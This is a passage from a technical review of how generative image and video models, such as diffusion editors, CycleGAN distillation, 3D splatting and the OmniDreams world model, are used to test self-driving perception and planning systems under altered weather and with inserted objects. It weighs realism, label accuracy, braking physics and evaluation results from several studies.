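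The validator accepted 3 of the 23 invalid images in the table, or 13%. This figure depends on the even split between accepted and rejected images in the sample, so it may not hold for a method such as inpainting, whose images nearly all pass. The counts leave out the 21 pairs that people disagreed on, which were probably the hardest to judge.

The validator for the lane-keeping tests compares only the outline of the road. It would probably miss a false lane line or a hard shadow drawn on the tarmac, and either could mislead a system that steers by lane markings.

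### From two seconds to 12 milliseconds

Diffusion models are slow for this kind of test. One edit took 0.9 seconds with instruction editing, 1.2 with inpainting and 2.2 with refinement. Editing lengthened a 2,000-step run from 16 minutes to between 53 and 77. Instruction editing was the fastest per image but had the longest runs, because the program had to repeat nearly half of the edits. Successive frames could also differ sharply, because the model generated each one separately.

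Baresi and colleagues solved both problems by distillation, training a small, fast network to imitate a large, slow one. For each condition, they made 2,000 pairs of original and edited images and trained a CycleGAN on them. A CycleGAN has two generators, one for each direction, and training penalises them when an image converted there and back differs from the original. The trained network edits an image in 12 milliseconds, and a full run takes 2% longer than one without editing. Each combination of condition and editing method needs its own network, so nine conditions and three methods required 27 networks.

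### What the 600 failures show

The researchers tested four lane-keeping systems. DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch are convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local patches. The fourth is a vision transformer, which relates all parts of the image to one another. The researchers chose nine conditions by how far the edited images were from the training images. Sunny, summer and afternoon were close, autumn, desert and winter were further away, and dust storm, forest and night were the furthest. They ran each system in every condition with each of three methods, and in these 108 simulations the cars left the lane or crashed 600 times. The simulator's built-in conditions produced 31 such failures.

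| System | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement | Simulator's own conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 107 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Chauffeur | 104 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| Epoch | 151 | 41 | 28 | 5 |
| Vision transformer | 49 | 33 | 46 | 8 |
| Total | 411 | 97 | 92 | 31 |

The 600 failures are not all separate defects. Epoch failed 80 times in three runs on dust storm, forest and night images made by instruction editing, and these failures were spread over 87.5% of the track's sections. It could hardly drive in these conditions, and one cause may explain most of the 80 failures. Part of the twentyfold difference also comes from more testing, because each system drove 27 edited runs while the simulator offers only a handful of conditions.

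Instruction editing caused more than two thirds of the failures, but people rated its images the least realistic. In a second survey, participants scored single images from 1 to 5, and instruction edits scored clearly lower than edits from the other two methods.

Baresi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the high count. The unrealistic images may mislead the driving systems even when the road is in the right place. The images are also further from the training data. They measured this with a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. Its average error reached 0.218 for instruction edits of the least familiar conditions, but no more than 0.082 for the other two methods.

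Neither reason is enough to determine which failures are caused by the driving system. A real dust storm would also be far from the training data, so the distance measure cannot be used to distinguish a dust storm from a badly generated image.

The editing method appears to have a large effect on the failure counts. The vision transformer had the fewest failures of the four systems with instruction editing but the most with refinement, where DAVE-2 had the fewest. A developer choosing between those two systems would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the editing method. Instruction editing also caused 35 failures in the sunny, summer and afternoon conditions, against 12 for inpainting. The weather is unlikely to be the cause, because the systems had trained on images much like these.

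The driving failures under inpainting are easier to attribute to the driving systems. The distilled network learned from images that keep the original road pixels, so it mostly changed the scenery, and a change in the look of the trees should not make a lane-keeping system leave its lane.

Some further support comes from retraining the systems on a mixture of original and edited images, which reduced misbehaviour in the simulator's own conditions by 35% on average and by as much as 82% in fog. The game engine renders that fog, so what the systems learned from the edits carried over to images from another source. This doesn't show whether it would also carry over to real fog.

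In a smaller experiment, the researchers edited CARLA's images for InterFuser, a system that uses three cameras and laser scans. They extended the mask and the validator to cover pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. In ten city scenarios, InterFuser committed no offences on the original images. On the edited ones, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles.

Some of the red-light offences may not be InterFuser's fault. A mask records where a traffic light is, but not which lamp is lit. The distilled network repaints the whole image, so it could dim a red lamp or shift its colour without lowering the validator's score. InterFuser might then reasonably drive on, and the test would record an offence. The laser scans would not help, because they do not show a light's colour. Someone would have to look at the 25 images to find out how many of the offences were InterFuser's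 fault.

### When snow changes the right action

Baresi and colleagues left rain and snow out of their 52 conditions because wet or icy roads offer less friction, so the correct driving action may change when the weather in the image does. DeepRoad treats heavy snow as a change that preserves the label, which is defensible only if the label is a steering angle on an easy road.

For a system that also controls speed, the difference is large. The braking distance from a speed v, leaving out the reaction time, is

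d = v² / (2 · μ · g)

where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g is 9.8 m/s². The simulator in *Investigating Value of Curriculum Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses coefficients of 0.8 for a dry road, 0.4 for rain and 0.28 for snow. At 80 km/h, the formula gives 31, 63 and 90 metres. The braking distances listed in the same paper for a sedan rise less steeply, from 105 metres in the dry to 133 on snow, so the exact effect is uncertain, but its direction is not.

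If a stopped lorry comes into view 60 metres ahead, beyond a bend, a car travelling at 80 km/h on a dry road can stop with room to spare. By the formula, it cannot stop in time on snow, so a careful driver takes the bend more slowly. If a tester adds snow to the image but still expects the dry-road speed, the test fails a system that slows down and passes one that would hit the lorry. *SceneFactory* (2026) cites a study of everyday driving in which rain raised the probability of human drivers slowing down by 23 to 29%.

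Fog and darkness also shorten the distance a driver can see, and Baresi and colleagues included both. They kept winter too, and an image model prompted for winter may well put snow on the road. These choices do little harm when the test judges a lane-keeping system only on staying in its lane. But a system that chooses its own speed may rightly act differently in the new conditions, so the tester has to judge the outcome, such as whether the car stopped in time, and lower the friction in the physics engine to match the picture.

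### Editing recordings of real drives

Baresi and colleagues edited the output of game engines. Other researchers edit photographs and video from real drives, where no simulator supplies an exact road mask.

General-purpose image editors can already change the weather or light in a single photograph convincingly. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) tested four such editors and two older rule-based programs by having them add fog, rain, snow or night to 40 clear-day images. Three VLMs judged each result, accepting it only if the added effect looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged. They accepted 95% of the edits by the best editor, Qwen, and 26% of those by the better rule-based program. They also rejected 7% of real rain photographs, perhaps because light rain is hard to see.

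Rule-based edits almost always failed by looking artificial, since a filter leaves every object where it was, whereas the judges cited only changed content in 74% of their rejections of edits by OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. They rejected 14% of that model's edits, so in about one judgement in ten they found that the scene itself had changed. The judges were three VLMs that agreed only moderately with one another, and no people checked their verdicts. Even so, the better editors clearly pose a danger for testing because their mistakes are harder to notice.

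A model that edits driving video has to keep its changes consistent from frame to frame and between cameras. Training such a model is also difficult, because nobody has recordings of the same traffic in sunshine and in snow. The main methods differ in how they deal with the lack of matching recordings.

Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SceneCrafter*, a project led by Waymo, generated the missing pairs, which show the same scene in different weather or light. They first trained a model on nearly 14 million short driving clips to generate eight camera views together, given the weather, the sun's position, a lane map and boxes for road users. They then used it to generate each scene twice. The second time, they reused the weights that determine how each part of the picture depends on the others, which kept the buildings and cars in place. They trained the final editor on one million such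 pairs. Eleven people compared its edits with those of two other methods and chose its weather changes as the most faithful 85.5% of the time. This ranking does not show whether the edits were faithful enough for a test.

Cosmos-Transfer, which CARLA can use to restyle its video, works from maps of a scene's edges and depth. These maps carry no colours or textures, so cars and distant details may change. Clear-weather maps also lack the snowbanks and puddles that the new weather should add. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (Bala, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a version of the model to driving, and *Cosmos 3* (2026) includes this kind of transfer as one mode of a general model.

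*WeatherEdit* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds weather to a 3D scene. A diffusion model first repaints the recorded frames, for example with snow on the pavement, using information from neighbouring frames and the front camera. The program then builds a splatting model from the repainted frames and adds moving blobs for raindrops, snowflakes or fog. A tester can make the snowfall heavier by adding blobs. Building the 3D model after repainting suits closed-loop tests, because the simulator can draw the snowy street from wherever the driving system goes. The researchers used image statistics to compare their edits with those of other methods on eight scenes. One of the other editors, TurboEdit, turned pedestrians into reflections on the wet ground.

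Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, started instead from recordings of real fog, rain and snow. They used existing models to make a rough clear-weather version of each recording, then trained a video model to turn that version back into the original. Because the target was a real recording, the model learned how real weather looks, including spray from tyres and drops on the windscreen. They then trained the model to remove weather as well, and used it to make better clear versions for further training.

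To keep the scene intact, they then rewarded the model for preserving lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles. A segmentation model marked these objects in the input and the output, and the reward was the overlap of the two sets of masks, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Average overlap rose from 0.54 to 0.69. That is still a loose match, but small shifts greatly reduce the overlap of thin objects. If a lane marking 10 pixels wide moves sideways by two pixels, its overlap falls to 0.67. An average of 0.69 may therefore come from many tiny shifts, which a test could tolerate, or from a few missing pedestrians, which it could not.

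Ning and colleagues also compared their model with others on 100 clear-weather videos. The table gives a realism score from a VLM that had real bad-weather videos for reference, and a measure of how much each model changed the structure of the picture. AutoAWG (*AutoAWG*, 2026) is another editor for driving video, and VACE is a general video editor.

| Method | Realism score (higher is better) | Change in structure (lower is better) |
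|---|---|---|
| RealWeather | 4.99 | 0.04 |
| AutoAWG | 4.82 | 0.03 |
| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | 4.16 | 0.02 |
| WeatherEdit | 3.63 | 0.07 |
| VACE | 2.24 | 0.01 |

VACE changed the structure least and its output looked least like bad weather, partly because a weak edit leaves most of the picture unchanged. Both columns are needed to choose an editor, since the structure score alone would favour one that barely adds any fog.

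Testers could use weather removal as a control by running a system on a real foggy recording and on a cleared version of it. The difficult images would then be real, and only the cleared ones would be generated. In *Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models* (2025), a detector missed trains in dense fog but found them after a video model had removed the fog. However, the model must guess at anything the fog hid completely.

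Editing images with increasingly severe weather can show where a system begins to fail. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) maps the conditions in which vehicle detection fails, using 102 edited versions of each photograph. The versions have different strengths and combinations of fog, rain and snow, but all vehicles stay in the same positions.

The *SceneCrafter*, *WeatherEdit* and *RealWeather* experiments did not run a driving system on the edited images. *Drive&Gen* (2025) ran a planner on fully generated video, with the traffic kept the same. Over five seconds, the planner's average distance from the human path was 0.858 without rain and 0.874 with it, a rise of less than 2%. These two scores alone are not enough to tell whether the planner handles rain well or the generated rain was too mild to affect it much.

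### Video that still brakes as if the road were dry

Video editing has its own form of the friction problem, because the camera's motion is part of the recording. If the recording car braked on a dry road, adding snow to the video leaves it stopping at the same point. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *muSync-GS* with three video editors, Cosmos, LTX-Video and VACE. The edited videos kept the camera's original pitching motion almost exactly, with correlations of 0.99 or more, so they did not show the longer braking that the new weather required.

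In their own method, the amount of rain or snow determines both how the scene looks and how the car moves. The program calculates the depth of water or snow on the road, uses it to set the friction and draw the road surface, and calculates how the car would slow down and tilt forward. It then moves the virtual camera through a splatting reconstruction to match. Measured against CarSim, an established vehicle-dynamics simulator, the error in the car's forward progress was about 20 times smaller than in the best of the three edited videos.

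That comparison favours their method, because they had tuned their vehicle model to CarSim. They also checked it on 14 real braking events in an Audi, but only for how far the car tilted in the first half second. They have not yet used measurements of tyre friction on real roads, and the model covers straight-line braking but not steering. It can therefore correct the braking distance in an edited video, but not the path of a car that slides in a bend.

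## Adding rare objects and road users

Unlike a weather edit, an inserted object is usually meant to change the correct driving action. If a cow is added to the lane, the car should brake, and the human driver's recorded path is no longer a usable reference because it runs through the cow's position. Whether the car passes the test depends instead on where the cow is, so the image must show the cow at its recorded position.

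### What a correct insertion must get right

A program that inserts an object into a driving scene must correctly model its position on the road, size, contact with the ground, occlusion by other objects, lighting and shadow, motion over time, and appearance in each camera. It must also label the object's type and position correctly.

An object's position, its size in the image and the point where it touches the ground depend on one another. On a flat road, the contact point in a single camera image indicates how far away the object is. For a camera with a focal length of f pixels mounted at height h, an object of height H at distance d is f · H / d pixels tall and touches the road f · h / d pixels below the horizon. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a one-metre animal at 40 metres is 25 pixels tall and touches the ground 37.5 pixels below the horizon.

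If an editing model draws the 25-pixel animal with its feet 50 pixels below the horizon, the animal appears to be 30 metres away and 0.75 metres tall. The 12.5-pixel error produces a smaller animal ten metres closer. If the label still puts the animal at 40 metres, the driving system gets ten extra metres in which to stop and may pass a test that it should fail. If the model draws the feet 30 pixels below the horizon, the animal appears to be 50 metres away. A system that brakes for that distance may hit the labelled position, and the test then records a crash that the image caused.

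Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, meet most of the eight requirements with ordinary 3D graphics. They insert a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving recordings. Because real roads slope, their program fits a plane to the laser-scan points around the object and stands the object on it. To work out which parts of the scene should hide the object, the program uses a neural network's estimate of the distance at every pixel, corrected with the laser scan. The researchers found no errors of this kind in 100 randomly chosen views.

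The program draws the object in up to four cameras and at four successive moments, with a walking pedestrian's legs at a different point in the stride each time. It then checks that nothing has changed outside the object and the ground it darkens. Because the program chooses the object's 3D position before drawing it, the label is exact. Lighting is the weakest part because the program matches the colour of the sky and darkens the ground under the object, but draws no direct sunlight or cast shadow. On a sunny street, an inserted pedestrian would therefore lack the long shadow that the other pedestrians have.

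### Painting an object inside a projected box

Inpainting can also add an object to the road if the tester masks a patch of road instead of its surroundings. But the mask alone does not determine the object's size or position, since a large dog far away and a small dog nearby can both fit inside it.

*MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) therefore also gives the model a 3D box. It projects the box's eight corners into the image and gives the diffusion model their coordinates and distances, along with the masked scene and one reference photograph of the object. The model then generates the object in the camera image and the laser scan together. Otherwise, a system that uses both sensors would receive a picture of a car and a scan of an empty road. *DriveEditor* (2024) also uses 3D information to guide object edits.

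To train the model, the researchers hide a real car or pedestrian in a recorded scene and have the model restore it using a photograph of it from another moment. The training therefore covers common road users. In their experiments, they placed objects only where another of the same kind had stood, to avoid results such as a car on the pavement. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would insert a rare object where nothing similar had stood, such as a moose in an empty lane.

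*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite order. A VLM picks suitable scenes from the nuScenes dataset and writes instructions for an image editor, which paints in hazards such as a collapsed road surface. A detector-based program then locates the hazard on the ground, and the researchers check that location against the images and the camera calibration. The method can add almost anything that an instruction can describe, but it has no geometric step to keep the cameras consistent and relies on a VLM to reject bad edits. People who inspected 168 of the approved images rejected five, or 3%, though a person might well overlook a misplacement of 12 pixels.

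### Placing a 3D model and blending it in

A tester who has a 3D model of the object can place it in a reconstructed street. The renderer gets its size, position, motion and appearance right in every camera, but the object keeps its original lighting and casts no shadow. Ljungbergh, Taveira and colleagues (2025), in *R3D2*, trained a one-step diffusion model to correct the lighting and add the shadow.

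They needed pairs of images that differed only in those effects. In about 300 reconstructed Waymo recordings, they removed the blobs of each recorded road user, which also removed the shadow if the road user was moving, and put a generated 3D model of the same object in its place. They then trained the diffusion model to turn the resulting rendering, which lacked the shadow, into the real photograph from the log.

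On image patches around the inserted objects, R3D2 cut FID from 30.0 to 10.6 but raised PSNR only from 19.4 to 20.5, a pattern also seen with Difix. R3D2 also worked on objects that another model had generated from text, cutting FID from 66 to 16, so testers can add objects that appear in no driving log. It processes 13 full-HD frames a second, enough for one camera running at the usual 10 frames a second.

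Some of the 3D models were slightly misaligned with the photographs in training, and as a result R3D2 sometimes changes an object's shape or position. The label then no longer matches the image, which undoes the main advantage of starting from a 3D model. R3D2 also handles each frame and each camera separately, so an object may flicker or look different in two cameras. Ljungbergh and colleagues measured only image quality and report no detector or planner results, so they don't show how often detectors miss R3D2's objects or how that compares with real objects.

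### Completing a vehicle from one logged image

Some rare events involve ordinary cars, such as one that cuts in from the next lane and shows a side missing from the log. *RECAST* builds the whole vehicle from a single logged image. A 3D generator, adapted with photographs of real vehicles, turns the cut-out image into a full set of blobs. *RECAST* then scales the result to the logged 3D box, adjusts its position until its surface matches the laser points, and adds a flat black blob underneath as a contact shadow.

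The researchers compared this vehicle with the incomplete one from the splatting reconstruction, giving both the same boxes and programmed motion. In nine Waymo scenes, the car cut in front of the tested vehicle, approached it head-on or stood still facing it, with two settings for each behavior. The image-based planner GTRS-Dense drove these 54 scenarios with each car. It avoided a collision in 12 scenarios with the incomplete car and in 34 with the completed one. The count was 33 with cars from the generator without the adaptation and 30 with cars from another generator, Asset Harvester. Almost all of the gain therefore came from having a complete car, whichever generator made it.

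The 22 extra runs show how much an image fault can affect a verdict, but not which verdict is right. The researchers report no real drives matching these encounters. The planner might do better still with a real car, or a clean generated car might be unusually easy for it to recognise.

### An animal with no box in the layout

World models have a different problem with rare objects. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model that generates each stretch of video from the preceding frames and an updated layout, which marks road users with boxes. A tester can paint a moose into the first frame, but the layout has no box for it. In the training data, road without a box was normally clear of moving objects. The layout therefore indicates an empty road at every step, which conflicts with the first frame. NVIDIA found that this mismatch often produced visual faults and inconsistent motion.

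NVIDIA then fine-tuned a variant of the model on incomplete layouts, randomly removing the boxes of moving road users but keeping those of parked vehicles. When a cyclist's box was missing, the model had to draw the cyclist using the earlier frames and the surrounding scene. After this training, an unusual object in the first frame can stay in the video and move plausibly without a box. NVIDIA supports this with example images, but does not report how often the objects persist or compare the videos with footage of real animals.

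The variant also leaves the moose without a label, so a simulator that detects collisions by comparing boxes would not register one if the car drove through the animal. The tester cannot set when the moose steps into the lane either, because the model determines how it moves. Training with missing boxes may also mean that a layout without boxes no longer guarantees an empty road, since moving objects could appear without them.

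A bounding box would restore an object's label but not its shape. Wong, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Point as Skeleton* that logs often contain only partial scans of road users, so they combine many scans into templates of common types, such as a sedan, an SUV or a pedestrian. They place these templates in the simulator's boxes to guide the image generator. A moose would also need a template, but few logs contain enough moose scans to make one.

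### Detectors tested on inserted objects

A standard object detector found 99.3% of the pedestrians and cars that Theodoridis and colleagues inserted. The lowest rate for any combination of object and distance was 95.7%. The researchers did not measure how often the detector finds real objects in the same positions, but rates this high make it unlikely that the inserted objects are hard to recognise.

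*Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025), a longer study of MObI, replaced 372 recorded objects with generated versions of themselves, so each generated object had a real counterpart. BEVFusion, a detector that uses cameras and laser scans, located the generated objects accurately, with a small gap between real and generated data. Because the objects were in places where they had really stood, the result supports the box method more than the insertion of rare objects.

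The fullest comparison with real rare objects is *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* by Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025). They took 179 photographs from LostAndFound, a dataset of real obstacles on roads, and used an inpainting model to replace each obstacle with objects generated from random combinations of words. After they removed failed edits, 3,539 images remained. They tested four open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a text prompt describes, and Faster R-CNN, an older detector with a fixed list of classes.

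| Detector and prompt | Real objects missed | Inpainted objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 25 of 179 (14%) | 582 of 3,539 (16%) |
| Grounding DINO, "object on the street" | 17 of 179 (9%) | 934 of 3,539 (26%) |
| OmDet, "object" | 27 of 179 (15%) | 879 of 3,539 (25%) |
| MDETR, "object" | 38 of 179 (21%) | 1,334 of 3,539 (38%) |
| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 46 of 179 (26%) | 1,747 of 3,539 (49%) |
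| Faster R-CNN | 142 of 179 (79%) | 1,356 of 3,539 (38%) |

With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed real and inpainted objects at about the same rate. With a different prompt, the two rates differed by 17 percentage points. Faster R-CNN missed far more of the real objects than of the inpainted ones. No single correction would convert a miss rate on inpainted objects into one for real objects, because the gap varies with the detector and can even reverse direction.

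Inaccurate bounding boxes may explain part of the gap. A detection counted only if it overlapped the labelled box by more than half. In a related experiment, Mütze and colleagues found that inpainted objects were often smaller than their labelled boxes, and relaxed the overlap rule. If the same happened here, some of the misses are correct detections of objects whose labelled boxes are too large. The counts also include very uncertain detections, and Grounding DINO produced about ten false ones per image, so a higher confidence threshold would raise the miss rates.

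Mütze and colleagues also ranked the scenes by the number of misses. The rankings from four differently inpainted versions of the dataset correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with each other but at only 0.44 to 0.61 with the real ranking, so agreement among generated datasets is a poor guide to their agreement with real data.

Mütze and colleagues also inpainted 2,000 objects at random positions on the road in each of several scenes. The objects that Grounding DINO missed clustered in particular areas, even when every object was a robot, so position mattered more than the type of object. A map of these areas could help testers choose where to put real obstacles on a closed road, which the researchers propose as future work.

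### Planners tested on inserted objects

Luo and colleagues ran seven planners on their 3,181 edited scenes, and the planned paths entered the hazard area in 78% to 92% of cases. Their main results cover only edited scenes, with no real hazards for comparison, so the figures combine planning mistakes with any errors in the editing or in the location of the hazard.

Theodoridis and colleagues can separate these causes better. They tested six planners, four built on VLMs and two on video generators, on every scene with and without the object. They placed the object where the recorded car would reach it within 0.5 to 2 seconds. They scored both plans against the object, so the difference measures how much the planner's reaction helped. Four of the planners produced safe plans at most 5.6 percentage points more often when the object was in the image. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 did best, gaining 36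 points for a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, but 62% of its plans in that setting were still unsafe.

The images are unlikely to be the main cause. Alpamayo 1.5 writes out its reasoning before it plans, and in most scenes with an inserted pedestrian, that reasoning included the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop. However, the path it then planned did not brake the car hard enough.

The researchers also ran a control with real objects, using 308 recordings with a vehicle standing 5 to 15 metres ahead. They changed only the speed reported to the planners, so that the test car appeared to be heading for a collision. Three of the planners use a single camera frame, so the false speed did not contradict their images. None of the three produced a safe plan when the collision was a second or less away. At 1.5 seconds, at most 1% of their plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s²,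 well under half of what a car can manage on a dry road, would have been enough. At two seconds, 23% to 29% were safe.

These planners therefore fail in front of real stationary vehicles too. Theodoridis and colleagues also fine-tuned one of them, ReCogDrive, on edited scenes. In a third of the training scenes, they placed the object beside the car's path instead of on it, so that the planner would not learn to brake at any trace of editing. Its share of safe plans in front of the real stationary vehicles rose from 6.8% to 54.2%, so what it learned from inserted objects carried over to real ones.

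The control covers stationary vehicles but not pedestrians or animals, and it includes only three of the six planners. All the tests are open-loop, so they cannot show whether a planner that brakes too gently in one plan would brake harder in the next plan half a second later, when the vehicle is closer to the obstacle.

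## Generating camera video from a road layout and the car's own actions

A world model needs only one starting image for each camera and, usually, a scene layout to generate the rest of a drive, whereas splatting, image editing and object insertion all start from a street that someone recorded or built by hand. The model generates the video a fraction of a second at a time, following the path the driving system has just chosen. The best documented world model for closed-loop tests is OmniDreams, which NVIDIA published in June 2026 with its code and trained weights.

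### What the inputs fix and what training supplies

A reconstruction stores one particular street as blobs, so a house looks the same when the car turns round and drives past it again. A world model instead generates video from the road layout, a short memory of its own recent frames and the patterns it learned from its training video, without storing a street.

If a test starts at a junction and the car drives off at 50 km/h, after ten seconds it is 139 metres away, in a part of the street that filled a few pixels of the starting image. The layout still fixes the lanes, the crossings and the positions of other road users, but the model makes up the house fronts, the hedges and the colour of each car that comes into view. A second run with different random noise would show the same lanes with different houses.

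This does no harm as long as the layout contains everything a careful driver would react to. The layouts in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* contain lane lines, road boundaries, stop lines, crossings, poles, traffic lights, signs and boxes for road users, but not potholes, brake lights or hedges that hide driveways. In NVIDIA's published example, signs and signals are plain grey shapes. Like the masks used in weather editing, these shapes do not show which lamp of a traffic light is lit.

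Some developers base the generated scenery on a real place. The Decoder's *Naver's Seoul World Model uses actual street view data* describes a model that the Korean internet company Naver trained on 440,000 Street View images of Seoul. For each new view, the program uses a photograph taken nearby and projects it into the new camera position using depth information. The photograph also guides the scene's appearance more loosely. Quality dropped significantly when the researchers removed either use of the photograph.

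Layouts usually come from logs, and a tester can edit them by moving or adding boxes. A diffusion model can also generate the layout itself. *Scenario Dreamer* (Rowe, 2025) generates the lane network and vehicle boxes directly, without first drawing them as a top-down image.

### How OmniDreams turns a layout into video

NVIDIA trained OmniDreams on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. It used 16,600 hours to adapt a general video model, Cosmos-Predict 2.5, to driving, and the other 4,944 hours, which have accurate maps and bounding boxes, to teach the model to follow a layout. NVIDIA dropped clips with sudden jumps in the recorded path, uncertain boxes or camera faults, and thinned out repetitive ones such as straight motorway driving.

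A program draws the road layout separately for each camera, placing each lane line on the pixels where the marking should appear. It draws road users as boxes, shaded to show which way they face. The drawings also reflect the car's own actions. If the driving policy steers left, the program draws the next layouts from further left, so the video model needs no separate steering signal.

A text prompt sets the weather, the light and the time of day. For training, NVIDIA had a VLM write three descriptions of every ten-second stretch of video, in about 40, 80 and 200 words, so that the video model would respond to both short and long prompts.

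The model's memory holds the network's intermediate results for recent frames. It covers 24 frames in the version with one camera and 32 in the version with four, or 0.8 and 1.1 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. The first frame also stays in memory. If a van that appeared after the first frame leaves the picture for two seconds, the layout still has its box but the memory no longer has its appearance, so it could return in another colour.

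The four camera views also have to be consistent with one another, for example when a cyclist passes from the front view into the left one. The memory holds eight compressed time steps per camera, so comparing every stored frame with every other would take 1,024 pairings. OmniDreams reduces this to 384 by first comparing frames over time within each camera, then comparing the four cameras at each moment.

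Training had three main stages. In the first, the model generated whole clips, and each frame could depend on later ones. Such a model is useless for a closed-loop test, because the later frames depend on decisions that the driving system has not made yet. In the second stage, NVIDIA therefore restricted each frame to the past and gave every frame its own noise level:

x_i = (1 − t_i) · z_i + t_i · e_i

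Here z_i is the clean frame i in compressed form, e_i is random noise, and t_i lies between 0 and 1. In one training example, the earlier frames might have a noise level of 0.1 and the newest one 0.9. This trains the model to continue from slightly damaged frames, like those it will generate itself.

The third stage is distillation, which cut generation to two noise-removing steps. During this stage the model continues its own generated frames instead of real ones. Two other networks then judge the result. One estimates how the clip would look as real driving video, and the other how it would look as typical output of the model being trained. Each value x in the clip gets the target

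target = x − (f_own − f_real)

If the network for the model's own output gives a pixel a brightness of 0.50 and the network for real video gives it 0.44, training lowers that pixel's brightness by 0.06.

NVIDIA scored the single-camera model after each stage on 1,000 clips kept out of training. One score, Fréchet video distance (FVD), compares the statistics of generated and real video, and lower is better. For the other two, NVIDIA ran a vehicle detector and a lane detector on the generated frames and compared the detections with the layout.

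| Version | FVD | Vehicle detection (higher is better) | Lane detection (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clips at once | 26.8 | 0.378 | 0.823 |
| Past frames only | 31.7 | 0.221 | 0.775 |
| Distilled to two steps | 24.8 | 0.400 | 0.828 |
| Distilled, with a faster decoder | 45.4 | 0.376 | 0.813 |

Letting the model use only past information lowered its vehicle-detection score by more than 40%, and distillation reversed that drop. NVIDIA attributes part of the recovery to the 58,000 high-quality and difficult clips it chose for the last stage. NVIDIA gives no detector scores for the real recordings, so readers cannot tell whether a score of 0.400 is close to the best this detector could do on the same streets.

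The decoder is the network that turns compressed frames back into pixels, and NVIDIA's speed figures rely on the faster one. A tester who runs OmniDreams at the advertised speed therefore gets the FVD of 45.4 in the last row, although the detectors do only slightly worse on those images.

The one-camera model generates 68 frames a second at 1,280 by 704 pixels on a single GB300, an NVIDIA data-centre processor. With four cameras, one processor takes 1,289 milliseconds to generate 16 frames per camera, which cover only 533 milliseconds of driving. Four processors take 330 milliseconds and sixteen take 151.

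A software test does not have to run in real time, since the simulator can wait for the images. But generating the images for a 20-second test with four cameras takes about 48 seconds on one processor, so a thousand such tests take about 13 hours. NVIDIA says a reconstruction needs much less computing.

### Half a second between decisions

In NVIDIA's tests, OmniDreams supplies images to AlpaSim, the company's open-source driving simulator, which runs the driving policy, the physics and the traffic as separate programs. In each round of the closed loop, the policy plans a path, and the physics and traffic programs calculate positions for the next stretch of time. The OmniDreams server draws the layout for every frame in that stretch and generates the images. The simulator then passes each image to the policy at the moment a camera would have taken it.

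The model generates frames in chunks, each 16 frames long in the four-camera version. If the car or the traffic changed course within a chunk, the chunk's frames would be wrong, so AlpaSim holds both to their planned paths until the next chunk begins. A new chunk begins every 533 milliseconds, so a car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 metres before the policy can act on anything new. If the policy could plan ten times a second, the distance would be 1.4 metres.

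The extra six metres a car needs to stop in the chunked loop can change the result of a test. By the braking formula used earlier for snow, a car at 50 km/h on a dry road needs 12.3 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out just after a chunk has begun, the car needs 19.7 metres in the chunked loop and 13.7 metres in the faster one, leaving out any other delay. With the same driving policy and equally good images, it would hit a pedestrian 16 metres ahead in the chunked loop but stop in time in the faster one. The other drivers are just as slow to respond in the chunked loop, which can add collisions that quicker traffic would have avoided.

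NVIDIA considered letting the policy keep planning within a chunk without new images. That works for systems that can plan from an image older than the car's current position, an ability that is common in production software and rarer in research models. NVIDIA chose the fixed paths instead because they keep simulator events in the correct order. The one-camera version has chunks half as long, which cuts the distance to 3.7 metres. The stated goal for later models is to generate one frame at a time.

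### Drift over a 20-second run

Each chunk builds on frames that the model itself generated, so small errors carry into the next chunk and grow. NVIDIA measured this drift by cutting 20-second runs into four five-second windows and comparing each window with the same set of real front-camera video. It scored two versions of the distilled model, one trained from a teacher model with a short time span and the other from a teacher with a long one.

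| Teacher in distillation | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short span | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
| Short span, then long span | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

The short-span teacher had only evaluated short clips. In longer runs, the model's memory contained situations that training had not covered, and the picture began to shift. NVIDIA then continued the distillation with a teacher trained on longer clips. This cut the FVD of the last window by a third, but the final five seconds still score 2.8 times worse than the first five. NVIDIA says quality stays decent for minutes but gives no scores beyond 20 seconds.

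Drift matters most when the critical event comes late in a run. If the event comes 18 seconds in, the driving system sees it in the worst images of the run, so a failure there is weak evidence against the system. Testers can avoid much of this problem by starting the run a few seconds before the event. With many runs, they can also check whether failures are more common towards the end.

### Other models, published and shown

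Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It adapts Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates laser scans as well as camera images. Engineers can give it a different driving path, for example to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can also change the scene layout, including the state of the traffic lights, which OmniDreams' grey shapes would not specify, or describe a change or a whole scene in words.

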